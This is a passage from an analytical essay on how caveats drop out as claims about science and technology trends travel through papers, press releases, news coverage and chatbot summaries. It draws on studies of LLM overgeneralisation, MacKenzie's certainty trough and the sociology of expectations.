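Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases, which scientists usually approve, though journalists added some. The study was observational, so it cannot show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A paper that is easy to read too strongly could have led both the press officer and the journalist to make the same mistake. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so the releases are the likely cause.

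*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported that exaggerated causal claims in press releases became less common after an academic study of health news appeared. University press offices may have taken notice, but the timing does not prove that the study caused the decline.

None of the three categories covers a rate of growth or a date. Drawing a conclusion about people from research on mice comes closest to a forecast, because both extend a result beyond what anyone measured.

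Chatbots now write many of the summaries that people read. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models write 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it left out how many people or things a result applied to, used the present tense, or recommended an action. One group of medical researchers had concluded that a drug, at weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, and left out the doses and the 26 weeks.

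Summaries by LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek contained broad conclusions more often than the original medical abstracts, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. For Anthropic's Claude models, the difference was never more than 20 points. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, while reducing the randomness of the output to zero cut the odds by 76 percent. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and developers have since replaced them, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

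The change of tense matters most for trend claims, because "has doubled every seven months" describes the past, while "doubles every seven months" sounds like a rule. But Peters and Chin-Yee did not study forecasts or check whether summaries kept margins of error. Also, 54 percent of the 200 original abstracts already contained a broad conclusion before the chatbots summarised them.

### Who is most certain

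These studies follow a claim from text to text. Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who later wrote about Altman's logarithm, instead compared how certain different groups of people are about a technology. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he called it an oversimplification to say that people trust a technology more the closer they are to it, and proposed a different pattern.

The trough is a dip in a chart of people's uncertainty about a technology, with those who produce the knowledge on the left and those furthest from it on the right. The producers are fairly uncertain because they know about the guesses and repairs behind their results. Outsiders and supporters of rival technologies are uncertain too, because they distrust the institutions involved. Uncertainty is lowest in the middle, among people who are committed to the technology and use its results but do not produce them.

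People who posted METR's chart often read it as a sign that AI would soon replace office workers, though its first author stressed how uncertain a single time horizon is. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe described how models look to the people who produce them, saying that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them". She still relies on climate models, partly because scientists constantly check them against observations.

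Myanna Lahsen tested the idea of a certainty trough by observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. Work on climate models is spread across many sites, so producers were hard to tell apart from users. Modellers were also sometimes worse than some users at spotting the faults in their own models. The same objection applies to claims about trends. Brockman helped to run the organisation that measured the growth of training compute, yet his testimony to Congress was more confident than the organisation's blog post. The trough fits most of the people who repeated these trends better than it fits originators with something to promote.

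In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie argued that operators who believe a computer is completely reliable may make it dangerous. Designers have generally assumed otherwise, so they added backup systems and hardware that limits damage, which made the machines relatively safe. He called this a self-negating prophecy. Similarly, a planner who treats a forecast as certain has no reason to prepare for it to fail.

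### Why the confident version is useful

People also choose the confident version because they can do more with it. This is a central idea in the sociology of expectations, which studies the effects of promises about technology before anyone knows whether they will come true. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described the mechanism in the 1990s. Someone promises that a technology will reach a certain level. Funders and companies put the promise on their agendas, and anyone who ignores it risks falling behind. Researchers then have to deliver what had been only a possibility, and this activity makes the promise look more credible.

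Mads Borup and colleagues stressed in a 2006 review of the field that expectations attract investment and coordinate people who have never met. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, wrote that collective excitement about a technology mobilises resources, draws in new participants, creates pressure to respond faster and clouds judgement.

Qualified predictions are hard to use for planning or raising money. A machine maker can prepare for a date, as suppliers did with the roadmap that chip makers built on Moore's law, but it cannot schedule deliveries around "probably between 2026 and 2032, if demand holds". Qualifications also weaken a request for money, because a sponsor has to compare it with others that sound more certain.

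Most of the evidence for this account comes from case studies, and it is easy to fit a successful technology into the story afterwards. Greenberg looked at funding more directly. He asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 grant proposals related to the amyloid belief and received nine. In eight of them he found selective citation or claims that the cited papers did not support. In one, the applicants justified their focus on amyloid by stating that its build-up "is an early event in the disease", although one of the two papers they cited had offered this only as a hypothesis. All nine proposals had won funding, so Greenberg could not compare them with rejected ones to see whether the stronger claims helped.

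### When researchers start the hype

A qualification can also be missing from the paper itself. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, placed much of the responsibility for AI hype on researchers and developers. They often test systems under cleaner conditions than those of actual use. A program trained on medical images from one hospital, for instance, may fail in another. Many also leave out estimates of uncertainty or describe a benchmark as a test of something much broader, such as reasoning. A journalist who reports such a result accurately will still mislead readers.

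Researchers' choice of words has a similar effect. In their paper on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, its developers described it as "superhuman" and as working "without human knowledge". Thais objected that the people who built it understood the game's rules and goals. In its narrower technical sense, "without human knowledge" meant that AlphaZero learned without examples of human play, but few readers outside the field would know that.

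Thais also linked hype to funding, using the social scientist Steve Rayner's idea of the "novelty trap". Investors expect quick returns, so researchers and developers have reason to exaggerate how new and fast-moving their work is and to play down doubts about its safety and reliability. The argument is plausible, but Thais relied on examples and earlier literature and did not count how often researchers exaggerate.

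### Simplification, self-interest and too much caution

Reaching a wide public may require losing some detail. A headline has no room for a paper's methods, and Peters and Chin-Yee agreed that broad statements can make science easier to understand. But they also tested whether summaries must broaden a claim, by comparing the chatbots' summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the original articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in the experts'.

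A short summary can therefore keep the limits of a claim. This is weaker evidence about newspapers, because the experts were writing for other doctors. But university press releases are aimed at a wider audience, and for each kind of exaggeration, at least 60 percent of them stayed within what the paper supported.

Self-interest is a stronger rival explanation. UUNET sold network capacity and Nvidia sells chips, so both had reason to prefer the stronger version of a trend. In a survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own press releases were exaggerated. Yet exaggeration did not clearly increase coverage. Journalists covered 59 percent of the press releases with exaggerated advice and 52 percent of the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. Press releases with caveats got no less coverage than those without.

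The scientists may have been wrong about what attracts journalists, or they may have wanted something other than coverage, such as to impress a funder. Even a small incentive may be enough to make a scientist leave out a qualification. Puy and colleagues noticed that authors usually put the irrigation figures in the first lines of a paper, to show that their subject was important. They had little to gain, but a large round number made a better opening than a range from 18 to 50 percent.

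Restoring every qualification would not solve the problem, because too much caution can also mislead. SciLogs' *How should we talk about Climate Models?* reports the historian Paul Edwards's warning that when scientists speak of uncertainty, many people understand something different. A scientist may mean a known range around a result, while a listener thinks the whole result could be wrong. Sumner and colleagues also acknowledged that some journal articles may be too cautious, in which case a stronger press release would be more accurate.

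Critics of hype can make this mistake too. Thais quoted Jensen Huang's 2017 statement that "we can realize this vision" of self-driving cars "right now", which was years too early. But Thais also judged in 2024 that safe and reliable autonomous vehicles were still not imminent. Waymo now runs paid driverless rides in several US cities, and according to the company's own analyses, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A city official who relied on Thais's judgement to plan for 2026 would have been as unprepared as one who believed Huang in 2017.
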